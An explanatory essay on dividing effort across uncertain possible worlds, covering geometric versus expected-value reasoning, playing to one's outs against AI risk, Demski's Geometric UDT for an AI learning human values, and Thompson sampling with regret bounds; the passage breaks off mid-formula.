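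Because the altruist adds up value across worlds, a single far-fetched world can also dominate the plan. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a sixth world with a leverage of 300, and the original five share the other 99% equally. The person should then do no work in worlds 1 and 2, and work 31%, 48% and 59% of the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5, instead of 67%, 75% and 80%. If the leverage in the sixth world is above about 1,000, they should play all day in the other five. The plan can drop work entirely in some worlds because the separate players protect only the person's free time. A person who bargained in each world separately would avoid this, but would work just as hard in world 1 as in world 5.

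### When few rounds are left

Garrabrant considers several reasons why people might reject these arguments and put all their effort into the worlds where it counts most. One, which came up in the paperclip example, is that a person who cares about a huge total should treat their own contribution as a small addition to it. Another is that time may be running out.

The usual case for Kelly betting concerns what happens over many bets, so it seems not to apply when only a few remain. Other cautious habits also depend on having a future. Trying something new to learn from it is pointless if there is no time to use the lesson. People who have cooperated through a long series of games often betray each other near the end, when there is little cooperation left to lose. Garrabrant notes that the world needn't be ending for this argument to apply. If one approaching event will largely determine how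 the future goes, people might reasonably aim all their effort at it.

For the coin with a 60% chance of heads, "few" means one toss. Someone who stakes everything on a single toss has a 60% chance of finishing ahead of a Kelly bettor. If they stake everything on every toss, the chance falls to 36% after two tosses, because both must land heads, and to 8% after five. Anyone who chose the Kelly stake to finish ahead of their rivals should therefore abandon it only for the last toss.

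Other people shouldn't change their stakes, because the best stake doesn't depend on how many tosses remain, whether they have logarithmic utility or want the most money on average. Garrabrant replies that there are good reasons to bet the Kelly amount even once, and the reasons he has in mind are the claims of the bettor's possible selves. His reply depends on those claims, which are hard to defend when only one of the selves will exist.

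He adds, more practically, that if evolution and a lifetime of practice have trained people to divide their effort, they are probably better at that than at maximising expected value, and the last round is a bad time to try an unfamiliar strategy. This is sensible advice for someone playing a difficult game under pressure, but it is less relevant to someone who can work out the answer on paper.

Having little time left does weaken one reason for rest. If the volunteer takes evenings off only to work better next month, she should take fewer when the campaign ends this week. But Garrabrant's players want games for their own sake, and a player in the last week has as good a claim to an evening off as a player in the first.

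### Playing to one's outs

A person who expects to lose has a different reason to concentrate. Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase "play to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is slightly behind can try to limit the damage, but one who is far behind will almost always lose that way. That player should work out which cards could still win the game and play as though one is coming, even if it probably isn't.

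The farmer with the better nets could be in this position. An hour's work saves one sack in a drought, two in a flood and ten if locusts come. If the family needs 150 sacks to survive, nothing can save them in a drought, because spending all 100 hours on wells would save only 100 sacks. The farmer should dig no wells and spend at least 75 hours on banks and 15 on nets, which gives the family a 50% chance. Spending every hour on nets, which maximises expected grain, would give them a 20% chance, and so would dividing the hours by weight.

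Playing to one's outs therefore differs from maximising expected grain, because it follows from having a goal that one either reaches or misses. It can require spreading effort over several outs. The farmer should concentrate on a single disaster only if no other plan could reach the target. If the farmer needs 250 sacks, only the nets could provide enough.

Ladish applied the idea to human extinction in a post replying to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will very probably destroy humanity and had proposed that people aim to "die with dignity". Ladish thinks the two slogans express the same strategy, but finds talk of dying demotivating. Ladish also warns against assuming that a particular clever scheme will work. A card player knows the deck, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe may have to spend most of their time looking for outs.

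Commenters on Ladish's post thought this difference was more serious than Ladish did. One argued that people will play to the outs they can think of and may ruin others they never noticed. Another said that one out may be that things are less bad than they look, in which case ordinary careful play is better than a desperate gamble. Optimistic assumptions also take people further from the real situation as they add up. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 3%. Ladish replied that a shortage of people trying to make good plans was the bigger problem, and that people inclined to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

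Yudkowsky's proposed measure of success also affects where people should work. As Ladish describes it, people should maximise the log odds of survival, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Suppose a pessimist gives a 90% chance that the situation is dire, with a 1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that it is balanced, with a 50% chance of survival. One project would double the odds of survival if the situation is dire, and another would double them if it is balanced. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival to just under 2%, and a 50% chance to 67%. After weighting by probability, the first project adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 1.7. A pessimist who maximises the chance of survival should therefore choose the second project and work as though the pessimism were mistaken. Someone who maximises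 the average log odds over the two possibilities should choose the first, because each project adds the same amount to the log odds in the situation it targets, and the dire situation is nine times as likely.

Garrabrant agrees that people who expect to fail have a reason to take risks, but thinks they should consider how they might be wrong. If they have judged the situation correctly, everyone probably loses whatever they do. The best hope is that they have misjudged it, and then it would be especially bad if they took large risks on their own initiative.

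How widely this argument applies depends on the probabilities. Suppose a drastic plan would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 3% if the pessimists are right, but lower it from 60% to 40% if they are wrong. The plan reduces the overall chance of survival if there is more than about a 9% chance that they are wrong. If that chance is 5%, the plan is still worth trying. Garrabrant's reply is a good one against overconfident people, but it compares expected values, so it gives no special support to geometric means.

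Arguments about when advanced AI will arrive have the same structure. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual case for focusing on early arrival is that fewer people are preparing for it and the risk is higher. Later arrival would leave more time to train researchers and spend money well. Forethought also estimates that, if humans kept control, the future would be worth 30–50% more with arrival around 2035 than around 2027. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought calls the note rough, and concludes that people able to start work immediately probably have the most leverage if AI arrives early, and funders if it arrives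 somewhat later. Even if each of them concentrated on one date, their combined effort would be spread over several.

People choosing a career on this basis are more like the farmer than the volunteer, because they have to commit years of work before they learn when AI will arrive. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* explains how their view of the risk might affect the choice. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, and should prepare for that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may believe that humanity survives mainly if AI arrives late, and should prepare for a late arrival.

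## How can an updateless agent avoid ignoring one of its hypotheses?

The farmer and the volunteer know what they want, but an agent may be unsure what is worth wanting, so that its possible worlds differ in what counts as a good result. Demski's *Geometric UDT* is about such an agent, a superintelligent AI that has to learn human values from evidence because its designers can't write them down. Demski thinks there are good reasons to make such an AI updateless. But an updateless agent keeps its original weights whatever it observes, so it's hard to see how it could learn what people want.

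### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose an AI's designers have narrowed human values down to two equally weighted hypotheses, that people value puppies or that they value rainbows. The AI can tell which is true within three seconds of starting up, and it will then fill the universe with one or the other. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, but a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling the universe with the wrong one is worth nothing.

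The AI's policy specifies what to make in the world where people value rainbows (the rainbow world) and in the world where they value puppies (the puppy world).

| What the AI makes | Expected value if each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Expected value if each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in the rainbow world, rainbows in the puppy world | 0 | 95 |
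| Rainbows in the rainbow world, puppies in the puppy world | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to find out what people value and then make that. This calculation, by the LessWrong user cousin_it, shows that an updateless agent can behave exactly like one that learns. More generally, according to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated whenever its choice in one world has almost no effect on how well things go in other worlds or on how likely those worlds are.

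A version of Nesov's problem illustrates the condition. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the person first sees some practice tosses. If the coin then lands heads, the person loses $10 if they agree to pay. If it lands tails, they receive $100 if they would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the person would do after seeing those same practice tosses, they should use the tosses to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the chance of heads is above 10/11. But if Omega considers what they would do after every series of tosses they might have seen, they should ignore the tosses and always pay.

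### When a hypothesis cares about other worlds

The second column of the table has the same worlds but different values. If people value rainbows, they now value them equally in the rainbow world and the puppy world, so rainbows in both are worth 200 to them. Puppy lovers likewise value puppies in both worlds. Making rainbows in both worlds then has the highest expected value, which is half of 200, or 100. If people turn out to love puppies, the AI will learn this within three seconds but still won't make any puppies.

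Demski calls a hypothesis of this kind a "nosy neighbor". A utility function scores one world at a time, but that score can depend on a second world, because one world can contain facts about what would have happened in another. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Demski's example is a person who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, including patterns that no computer has ever displayed. Beliefs can have the same effect as values. If a powerful being in the puppy world creates or destroys puppies according to what the AI would have done in the rainbow world, the AI's choice there matters even to people who care only about their own puppies.

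A reader of an earlier Demski essay, *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024), found it hard to make sense of someone who values paperclips even in the world where they value staples. Demski replied that it doesn't have to make sense, because an agent that starts with a wide range of hypotheses will have some nonsensical ones, which are hard to get rid of without learning.

With Demski's numbers, the AI ignores the puppy hypothesis only if the hypotheses are very nosy. Suppose that under each hypothesis, goods in the other world are worth a fraction n of their value at home. In the puppy world, making rainbows then adds 100n to the rainbow hypothesis's payoff and making puppies adds 90 to the puppy hypothesis's, so the AI makes rainbows there only if n is above 0.9. If a universe of rainbows were worth 1,000, any n above 0.09 would be enough. The AI also makes rainbows everywhere if rainbow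 lovers care equally about both worlds and puppy lovers care only about their own, so one nosy hypothesis is enough.

One partial remedy is to give each hypothesis the same total amount of caring to spread over the worlds. Nosy rainbow lovers would then value a universe of rainbows at 50 in each world, less than the 90 for puppies. This protects puppy lovers who care only about their own world, but if they are nosy too, the values become 50 for rainbows and 45 for puppies, and the agent chooses rainbows again. A simpler remedy is to give nosy hypotheses no weight, but Demski rejects this because human values may be nosy.

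### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Demski proposes that the hypotheses should bargain. Geometric UDT has three steps:

1. Divide the prior, which is the agent's set of starting weights, into hypotheses.
2. Work out what an agent that does update would do, and how good that policy would be according to each hypothesis. This is the disagreement point.
3. Among the policies that are at least as good as this for every hypothesis, choose the one with the largest product of gains.

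If π is a policy and π₀ is what the updateful agent would do, the gain for hypothesis H is

E[utility if H is true and the agent follows π] − E[utility if H is true and the agent follows π₀]

where E stands for the expected value.

Demski also suggests weighting each hypothesis's gain by its probability, which in a Nash bargain means raising the gain to the power of that probability. The result then depends less on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. Without the weighting, splitting the rainbow hypothesis into two nearly identical ones would double its influence.

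In Demski's example, an updateful AI makes rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world. With nosy hypotheses, this gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Neither can gain from this starting point unless the other loses, because the AI can't fill the same part of a world with both rainbows and puppies. The largest possible product of their gains is therefore zero, and the AI keeps making rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world.

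So the split comes from the disagreement point, and multiplying the gains adds nothing. This policy has the same product as its reverse, in which the AI makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, because both give the hypotheses 100 and 90. To get the sensible answer, we have to add a rule that the AI sticks to the updateful policy unless another policy has a larger product.

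The outcome is a kind of proportional allocation. If the rainbow hypothesis had a weight of 0.8 and the evidence always revealed the truth, the AI would make rainbows in worlds with a total weight of 0.8. But it would make only one thing in each world, and the shares would match the weights only because the evidence was perfect.

With poor evidence, Geometric UDT can ignore a hypothesis completely. An updateful AI that maximises expected value makes puppies only if it becomes at least 53% confident that people value them. If it never sees useful evidence, it makes rainbows in both worlds. The bargain then starts from a disagreement point where the puppy hypothesis gets nothing and the rainbow hypothesis gets its maximum, so no deal could improve the outcome for the rainbow hypothesis. The farmer faces the same problem, with nothing to observe before the work is over. Demski suggests Thompson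 sampling as another possible disagreement point. The updateful agent would then pick a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability, which would change the outcome.

### A case where both hypotheses gain

The following example, which is not Demski's, illustrates a trade. Suppose each good is twice as easy to make in the other good's world. The rainbow world is dry, so the AI can produce either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90 there. The puppy world is wet and sunny, so the AI can produce either rainbows worth 200 or puppies worth 45 there. Under each hypothesis, both worlds matter equally, and each hypothesis has a weight of one half.

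| What the AI makes | Payoff if people value rainbows | Payoff if people value puppies | Expected value | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 300 | 0 | 150 | not allowed |
| Puppies in both worlds | 0 | 135 | 67.5 | not allowed |
| Each good in its own world | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Each good in the other's world | 200 | 90 | 145 | 4,500 |

Ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere. Geometric UDT rules this out because the puppy hypothesis would lose the 45 it gets from an updateful AI. It instead makes each good where it is easier to make, which produces twice as much of each as the updateful policy and so doubles both payoffs. No mixture of the four policies has a larger product. Its expected value is only five points lower than that of ordinary UDT.

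But under this policy, the AI fills the rainbow world with puppies, even though it knows the people there love rainbows. They have no complaint if they care just as much about the rainbows the AI would have made in a world that isn't actual. If the designers overestimated how nosy people are, and people care only about their own world, the policy is worth zero whichever hypothesis is true. The updateful policy gives people something they want either way.

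### The fair prior

Although Geometric UDT multiplies gains, Demski argues that the policy it chooses still maximises expected utility under some prior. The policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one hypothesis without being worse for another. Complete class theorems, which Demski discussed in *Complete Class* (2018), show that such a policy maximises some weighted sum of the hypotheses' payoffs. Demski calls these weights the "fair prior" to distinguish them from the agent's honest prior, which can lead the agent to ignore the correct hypothesis even after overwhelming evidence for it.

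In the constructed case, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50%. If the rainbow hypothesis had a weight of 40% instead, rainbows everywhere would score 120 and the trade would score 134. Any weight between about 18% and 47% makes the trade the best policy, so an agent with a prior in this range would choose it without bargaining.

In Demski's own example, the fair prior is much less useful. The split is optimal only if the AI has no reason to make more rainbows or more puppies, so 100 times the weight of the rainbow hypothesis must equal 90 times the weight of the puppy hypothesis. The weights are therefore 9/19 and 10/19, or about 47% and 53%. Under this prior, all four policies have an expected value of about 94.7, so the split is optimal only in the sense that it ties with the other three. If the weight of the rainbow hypothesis were slightly higher, the AI would make rainbows everywhere,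 and if it were slightly lower, the AI would make puppies everywhere.

The same thing happens whenever payoffs trade off along a straight line, as the farmer's did. An agent with the fair prior therefore needs something else to make it choose the split. If it strictly preferred the split to both ends, it would violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

*Total utilitarianism is fine*, a LessWrong post, makes the same observation about dividing a good between two people but denies that it is a problem. People want an even division because in real life each extra unit benefits a person less. Once the utility functions include this, a weighted sum can favour a compromise on its own. On this view, anyone who still thinks the sum gives the wrong answer has described the people's utilities incorrectly.

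The nosy example supports this up to a point. Suppose the payoff from each good grows with the square root of its total amount across both worlds, and one world's worth of rainbows still yields 100 and of puppies 90. Ordinary UDT with equal weights would then devote about 55% of resources to rainbows and 45% to puppies. Under the fair prior of 47% and 53%, an equal division would be better than any other.

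However, this doesn't help if some hypotheses about human values really are linear. If the puppy hypothesis alone followed a square root, ordinary UDT would devote about 10% of the resources to puppies. The designers can't fix this by correcting the utility functions, because they don't know which hypothesis is true, and the true one might be linear.

### Is making only rainbows a mistake?

In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, cousin_it argued that always making rainbows is the right answer on Demski's assumptions. If each hypothesis assigns its goods the same value in every world, the AI gains nothing by finding out which world is actual, so it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources.

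Demski answered that it depends on what the weights mean. If people's preferences really are half for rainbows and half for puppies, the AI should make rainbows. But if the weights express uncertainty about whether people truly value rainbows or puppies, people would be best served by an AI that maximised their true values. Making only rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for puppy lovers. Demski maintained that people can know that Geometric UDT is better for their true values without knowing what those values are.

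This is true if the alternative is an updateful AI, because the bargain leaves no hypothesis worse off than it would be under that AI, but it isn't true if the alternative is ordinary UDT. If people value rainbows, and value them equally in both worlds, ordinary UDT gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100. If they value puppies, ordinary UDT gives them nothing and Geometric UDT gives them 90. People who don't know which they value can't be sure which version of UDT is better for them.

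Demski came close to conceding this later in the exchange, agreeing that the case for making an AI track people's true values seems to assume that those values aren't nosy. But Demski also described the argument as a search for guarantees about the true values, whatever they turn out to be, and this is easier to defend. The split guarantees at least 90, while making only rainbows guarantees nothing. Choosing the split lowers expected value by five points in this example. If a universe of rainbows were worth 1,000, it would lower expected value by 455, from 1,000 for rainbows everywhere to 545 for the split. Someone who trusts the weights has little reason to give up that much for protection, but someone who made them up because they had no idea what people value might well do so.

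Others thought the designers had given the AI the wrong goal. One comment suggested that people want an AI to follow the process they themselves would trust to work out what to value, rather than maximise an average over hypotheses about it. Another proposed telling the AI to match the values it observes around it, instead of trying to satisfy the correct values everywhere. This turns the second column of the table back into the first, so the AI learns normally. But if people do care about other worlds, the AI would ignore part of what they want.

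### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Geometric UDT breaks down if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose we add to the constructed case one hypothesis that people want as many frogs as possible and another that they want as few as possible. Making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world still doubles the payoffs for the rainbow and puppy hypotheses. If this trade has no effect on the number of frogs, both frog hypotheses gain zero, so the product of all four gains is zero. If it changes the number of frogs, one of the frog hypotheses loses, which rules out the trade. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer the trade to the updateful policy, even though the trade may harm nobody.

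Demski accepts this problem and expects it can be improved on. When the trade doesn't change the number of frogs, the method Harwood used for the farmer's earthquake would work. If we add a tiny amount ε to every gain, the trade scores about 4,500ε² and the updateful policy scores ε⁴, so the trade wins as ε shrinks. But this method can't override a veto, so if the trade created a single extra frog, the hypothesis that people want few frogs would still block it.

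In the extreme case, every hypothesis has an exact opposite, so no change of policy can benefit one hypothesis without harming another, and bargaining achieves nothing. Demski thinks this will be common if the designers use machine learning, which can produce an extremely broad range of hypotheses. He suggests that a policy might need the support only of a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values. The AI could ignore any hypothesis outside the coalition. That is acceptable if the excluded hypotheses are absurd, but somebody still has to decide which ones are.

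### What counts as a separate hypothesis

The result also depends on which uncertainties the designers treat as differences between hypotheses. Demski describes two extremes in a later essay, *Coherent care*. If all the possible worlds belong to a single hypothesis, that hypothesis has no others to bargain with, and the agent follows ordinary UDT. If the designers divide the worlds finely enough, the agent behaves as if it had updated on everything.

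In Omega's original offer, an agent that puts both outcomes of the coin toss in one hypothesis pays, like any ordinary updateless agent. An agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses refuses, because under the tails hypothesis it would lose $100 and get nothing in return. Demski thinks an agent may reasonably refuse if it wants to do well in the real world, whichever that is. Designers who use Geometric UDT must therefore decide which possible worlds to group together, so that the agent will accept a loss in one for a gain in another, much as Garrabrant has to decide where to stop adding and start multiplying. *Coherent care* describes this picture as not completely worked out.

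*In defense of open minded UDT* gives an example in which Omega comes five times, using the same coin toss each time, and the agent starts with $500. An agent that maximised expected money would pay every time, leaving it with nothing if the coin landed tails. Demski instead maximises the product of the money in the two worlds, measured from zero, and the agent compromises by paying twice. This leaves $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads, which has a slightly larger product than paying three times. The compromise depends on using zero as the disagreement point, which Demski later replaced. Geometric UDT measures gains from what an updateful agent would have, and the agent then never pays. An updateful agent would keep its $500 after tails, so even one payment makes the tails side worse off.

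### Why an updateless agent might distrust its prior

Bargaining would be unnecessary if the agent had a good prior. Demski argues in an earlier essay that it usually won't have one, because an agent that needs to learn about the world has to start by taking a very wide range of possibilities seriously, including some strange ones. For example, the agent might have ended up in a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. If the prior gives this world enough weight, an updateless agent will try to please the lizards by refusing to pay Omega, even when it can see that it is on Earth.

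An updateful agent stops caring about the lizards once it sees that it isn't in their world. A reader suggested that lizards who reward a policy might offset others who punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel out. A more realistic fear is that in many situations, imaginary worlds will influence the agent more than what it knows about the real one.

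One solution would be for the agent to update eventually, using a prior that takes in each observation only after a delay. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An ordinary updateless agent who values each dollar equally keeps paying as long as it can, while this agent would pay for a while and then stop. The drawback is that it would want to prevent itself from stopping if it could, because the payments looked like a good deal before the toss. Demski uses the idea to show how UDT can refuse to learn, but doesn't claim that every rational agent must update eventually.

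In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a different solution, in which the agent revises its prior only when it thinks of something new. They are concerned that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of every relevant possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan when it thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent still judges its policy from the starting point.

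One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. The other driver can predict her policy perfectly, so she plans never to swerve and expects the other driver to give way. Then she sees the other driver keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks how likely such a driver should have seemed at the start. Her expected payoff is −10 times that probability if she never swerves and −1 if she swerves, so she should swerve if the probability is above 10%.

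But an ordinary driver can predict this too. By refusing to swerve, that driver can cause Alice to have the thought and give way, when she would have got 0 by being stubborn. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, because an agent that can never change its mind will sometimes crash into a driver who was never going to swerve.

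Demski presents Geometric UDT as an explicit model of some of these ideas, but it deals with a different weakness in the prior. It protects hypotheses that the agent has thought of and would otherwise override. It can't help Alice, because the bargain can't include a hypothesis she hasn't thought of. An agent could combine the two approaches by bargaining again each time it thought of a new hypothesis, but other agents could then gain by choosing which hypotheses to suggest to it. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as their beliefs. Demski's AI would need to be open-minded about its values if people turned out to value neither puppies nor rainbows.

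## Does Thompson sampling justify a proportional split?

In 1933, William Thompson asked how doctors should test two drugs when they don't know which is better. If they gave every patient the drug with the better record so far, a few unlucky results could make them abandon the better drug for good. Thompson suggested giving each drug to a share of the patients equal to the probability that it is the better one. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), researchers largely ignored the idea for decades, but companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. Its success looks like practical evidence for dividing effort across possible worlds in proportion to their weight.

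### How the algorithm works

Suppose the farmer can sow one of two new kinds of wheat each year, A or B. Each has a fixed chance of producing a good crop, and at the start the farmer thinks every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is a two-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler's choice between two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds.

Each year the farmer draws one possible success rate for A and one for B, at random from their current beliefs. Together the two numbers make up a hypothesis about the wheat. The farmer sows whichever kind would be best if that hypothesis were true, then updates on the result. Four years might go like this:

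1. The farmer draws 35% for A and 62% for B, so they sow B. The crop fails, which raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 67%.
2. The farmer draws 71% for A and 20% for B, and sows A. The crop succeeds, and the probability rises to 83%.
3. The farmer draws 44% for A and 52% for B, and sows B, even though A looks better overall. The crop succeeds, and the probability falls to 70%.
4. The farmer draws 80% for A and 41% for B, and sows A. The crop succeeds, and the probability rises to 80%.

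In the fifth year, the farmer has an 80% chance of sowing A. The draws come from the farmer's own beliefs, so the chance that A gets the higher number equals the probability the farmer assigns to A being better.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Thompson sampling is also called probability matching. Psychologists use that name for a different behaviour, predicting each outcome as often as it happens. Someone who uses Thompson sampling and knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will predict heads every time.

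### Three rules for acting on uncertain hypotheses

Garrabrant compares Thompson sampling with two other rules. All three start from the agent's current weights for its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a best action, the one that would earn the most if that hypothesis were true.

- Expected reward: take the action with the highest expected reward.
- Plurality: maximise the probability of taking the action that is best according to a randomly drawn hypothesis.
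- Thompson sampling: maximise the geometric mean of that probability across the hypotheses.

Suppose the farmer with the better nets has to spend all 100 hours on one preparation. To maximise expected reward, the farmer chooses nets, as before. Under plurality, the farmer chooses wells, because a drought is the likeliest disaster. Under Thompson sampling, the farmer draws lots, with a 50% chance of wells, 30% of banks and 20% of nets.

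To see why, let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the probabilities that each action is best, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the farmer's chances of taking it. Plurality maximises

P₁q₁ + P₂q₂ + P₃q₃

As in the proof for expected value, this is highest when one action, here the likeliest, gets all the probability. Thompson sampling maximises

q₁^P₁ × q₂^P₂ × q₃^P₃

The q's add up to 1, as the shares of the farmer's hours did, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. The best choice is to make each q equal to its P.

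But this geometric mean averages probabilities, not harvests. The farmer who draws lots saves the same amount on average in each world as one who divides the hours 50, 30 and 20, yet has a 62% chance of preparing for the wrong disaster and saving nothing. The farmer who divides the hours always saves something. Thompson sampling therefore doesn't justify splitting effort to avoid ruin.

### The earlier derivation from relative entropy

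Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already derived the same rule differently. They imagine a designer who could build an ideal specialist for any known environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. The designer wants one agent that behaves as much like the right specialist as possible.

Their measure of the difference is relative entropy, which is the average number of extra bits it takes to record one agent's behaviour in a code that suits another's. If the right specialist always takes a certain action, and the designer's agent takes it with probability q, the relative entropy is −log q. Averaged over the possible environments, this comes to

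−(P₁ log q₁ + P₂ log q₂ + P₃ log q₃)

This is the logarithm of Garrabrant's score with the sign reversed, so minimising it gives the same answer as maximising the score. For a single choice between actions, the two derivations are the same calculation. Garrabrant thinks of it as giving each hypothesis fair representation, while Ortega and Braun think of it as compressing the agent's experience.

Ortega and Braun also cover specialists who act at random, and they address a problem that arises over several rounds. Suppose the farmer draws the flood hypothesis and builds banks, which a drought specialist would never do. If the farmer treated their own action as evidence, they would conclude that a drought was impossible and build banks forever. Ortega and Braun therefore treat actions as interventions, so the agent learns only from what happens after it acts. Garrabrant's version avoids the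 problem because his hypotheses predict only how the environment responds.

Neither derivation gives an agent a reason to maximise this score. Both use a logarithm, and without it the farmer would return to plurality and its corner solution. Ortega and Braun note that minimising relative entropy differs from maximising expected utility, and leave open whether their rule is a principle in its own right or an approximation to something better. The case for Thompson sampling therefore depends mainly on how well it learns.

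### The wolves in the woods

Garrabrant's main example concerns a false hypothesis that discourages anyone from testing it. Suppose a messenger walks to the next village every day. Going by road earns 1, while going through the woods earns 2 if they are safe and nothing if wolves attack anyone who goes in. The messenger gives the wolf hypothesis a 60% probability, but there are no wolves.

The woods have an expected reward of 0.8, so a messenger who maximises each day's expected reward takes the road. Plurality also selects the road, because it is 60% likely to be the better route. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the road, so walking it never changes their weights, and the messenger could avoid the woods for a lifetime without seeing any evidence of wolves.

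With Thompson sampling, the messenger has a 40% chance of entering the woods each day, and first enters them after two and a half days on average. The wolves hypothesis then drops to zero probability, and the messenger goes through the woods every day.

A common alternative is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. This also exposes the false hypothesis, but the messenger keeps wasting days on random trips after there is nothing left to learn. Exploring less often over time doesn't always work either. Suppose the hypothesis is that wolves attack only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the messenger explores on day t with probability 1/t. There is a 29% chance that the messenger avoids the woods on all of those days. Thompson sampling does better because it explores when the hypotheses imply different best actions. Garrabrant sketches a proof that, if the true hypothesis starts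 with some weight and the best action is better by a clear margin, the probability of taking the best action approaches 1.

This is a good argument against looking only one day ahead, but a weaker one against maximising expected value. The first trip into the woods lowers the messenger's expected reward that day by 0.2, but has a 40% chance of revealing a route that earns an extra 1 every day afterwards. A messenger who wants the highest expected total and expects to make even one more trip should go into the woods immediately, and so finds the better route sooner than one who uses Thompson sampling. Garrabrant says he considers only the next reward mostly for simplicity.

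But planning ahead is often impractical. Ortega and Braun compared Thompson sampling with the Gittins index on ten-lever bandits over 1,000 rounds. The Gittins index gives the best plan for an agent that discounts future rewards at a steady rate. It did much better in the early rounds and about equally well by the end, but it took several hours to calculate in advance.

Someone who plans ahead can also keep believing a false hypothesis. If a wolf attack would be fatal, going into the woods has a 40% chance of doubling the messenger's lifetime earnings and a 60% chance of ending them. Even a messenger who plans for the whole future should then stay on the road, and will never find out that the woods are safe. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a bad enough prior can make an expected-value maximiser stick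 to an arbitrarily bad policy in this way, as long as the policy earns something.

On the first day, Thompson sampling would send this messenger into the woods with 40% probability. That turns out well only because there are no wolves. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent that is certain to learn the best policy must eventually explore every trap, in case it contains treasure. Once the agent is stuck in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so any of them counts as optimal.

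### How much reward it loses while learning

Researchers measure learning methods by their regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with someone who knew the best action from the start. Russo and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) gives bounds on regret that depend on how uncertain the agent is about which action is best. As *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) states the result, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

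√(Γ × H × T)

Here H is the entropy of the best action, which is the number of bits the agent lacks about which action is best. Γ is the information ratio, which *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes as roughly how much reward the agent gives up for each bit it learns about the best action. Because of the square root, 100 times as many rounds lead to only ten times as much regret, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

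Leike and colleagues proved a weaker result for a much wider range of environments. The agent's expected performance approaches the best possible, and its average regret per round approaches zero if it can always recover from its mistakes. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled an open question about tasks in which each action affects what the agent can do next. The agent draws a complete model of its environment, follows the best plan for that model through one attempt at the task, and then updates. They proved that over many attempts, its regret grows no faster than the best rate any method can guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for any prior, but the regret is averaged over possible environments, weighted by their prior probability, so the result guarantees little if the prior is badly wrong.

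An agent has to keep trying actions that might be best, but it doesn't have to try them in proportion to their probability of being best. Other methods have guarantees similar to Thompson sampling's without randomness. An upper confidence bound rule estimates the highest average reward that is still plausible for each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule would send the messenger into the woods on the first day. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) analyses the regret of both methods with the same mathematics. In simulations of a website that recommends lists of items, Russo and colleagues found that neither method always had lower regret. With 1,000 items, Thompson sampling had a total regret of 72, compared with 115 for the best-tuned confidence rule. With 50 items, the tuned rule had a total regret of 160, compared with 183 for Thompson sampling.

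### Is the proportional rate the best rate?

Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, asked what Thompson sampling optimises in each round. They showed that with two actions, it chooses the expected reward x that minimises

(M − x)² + Cx

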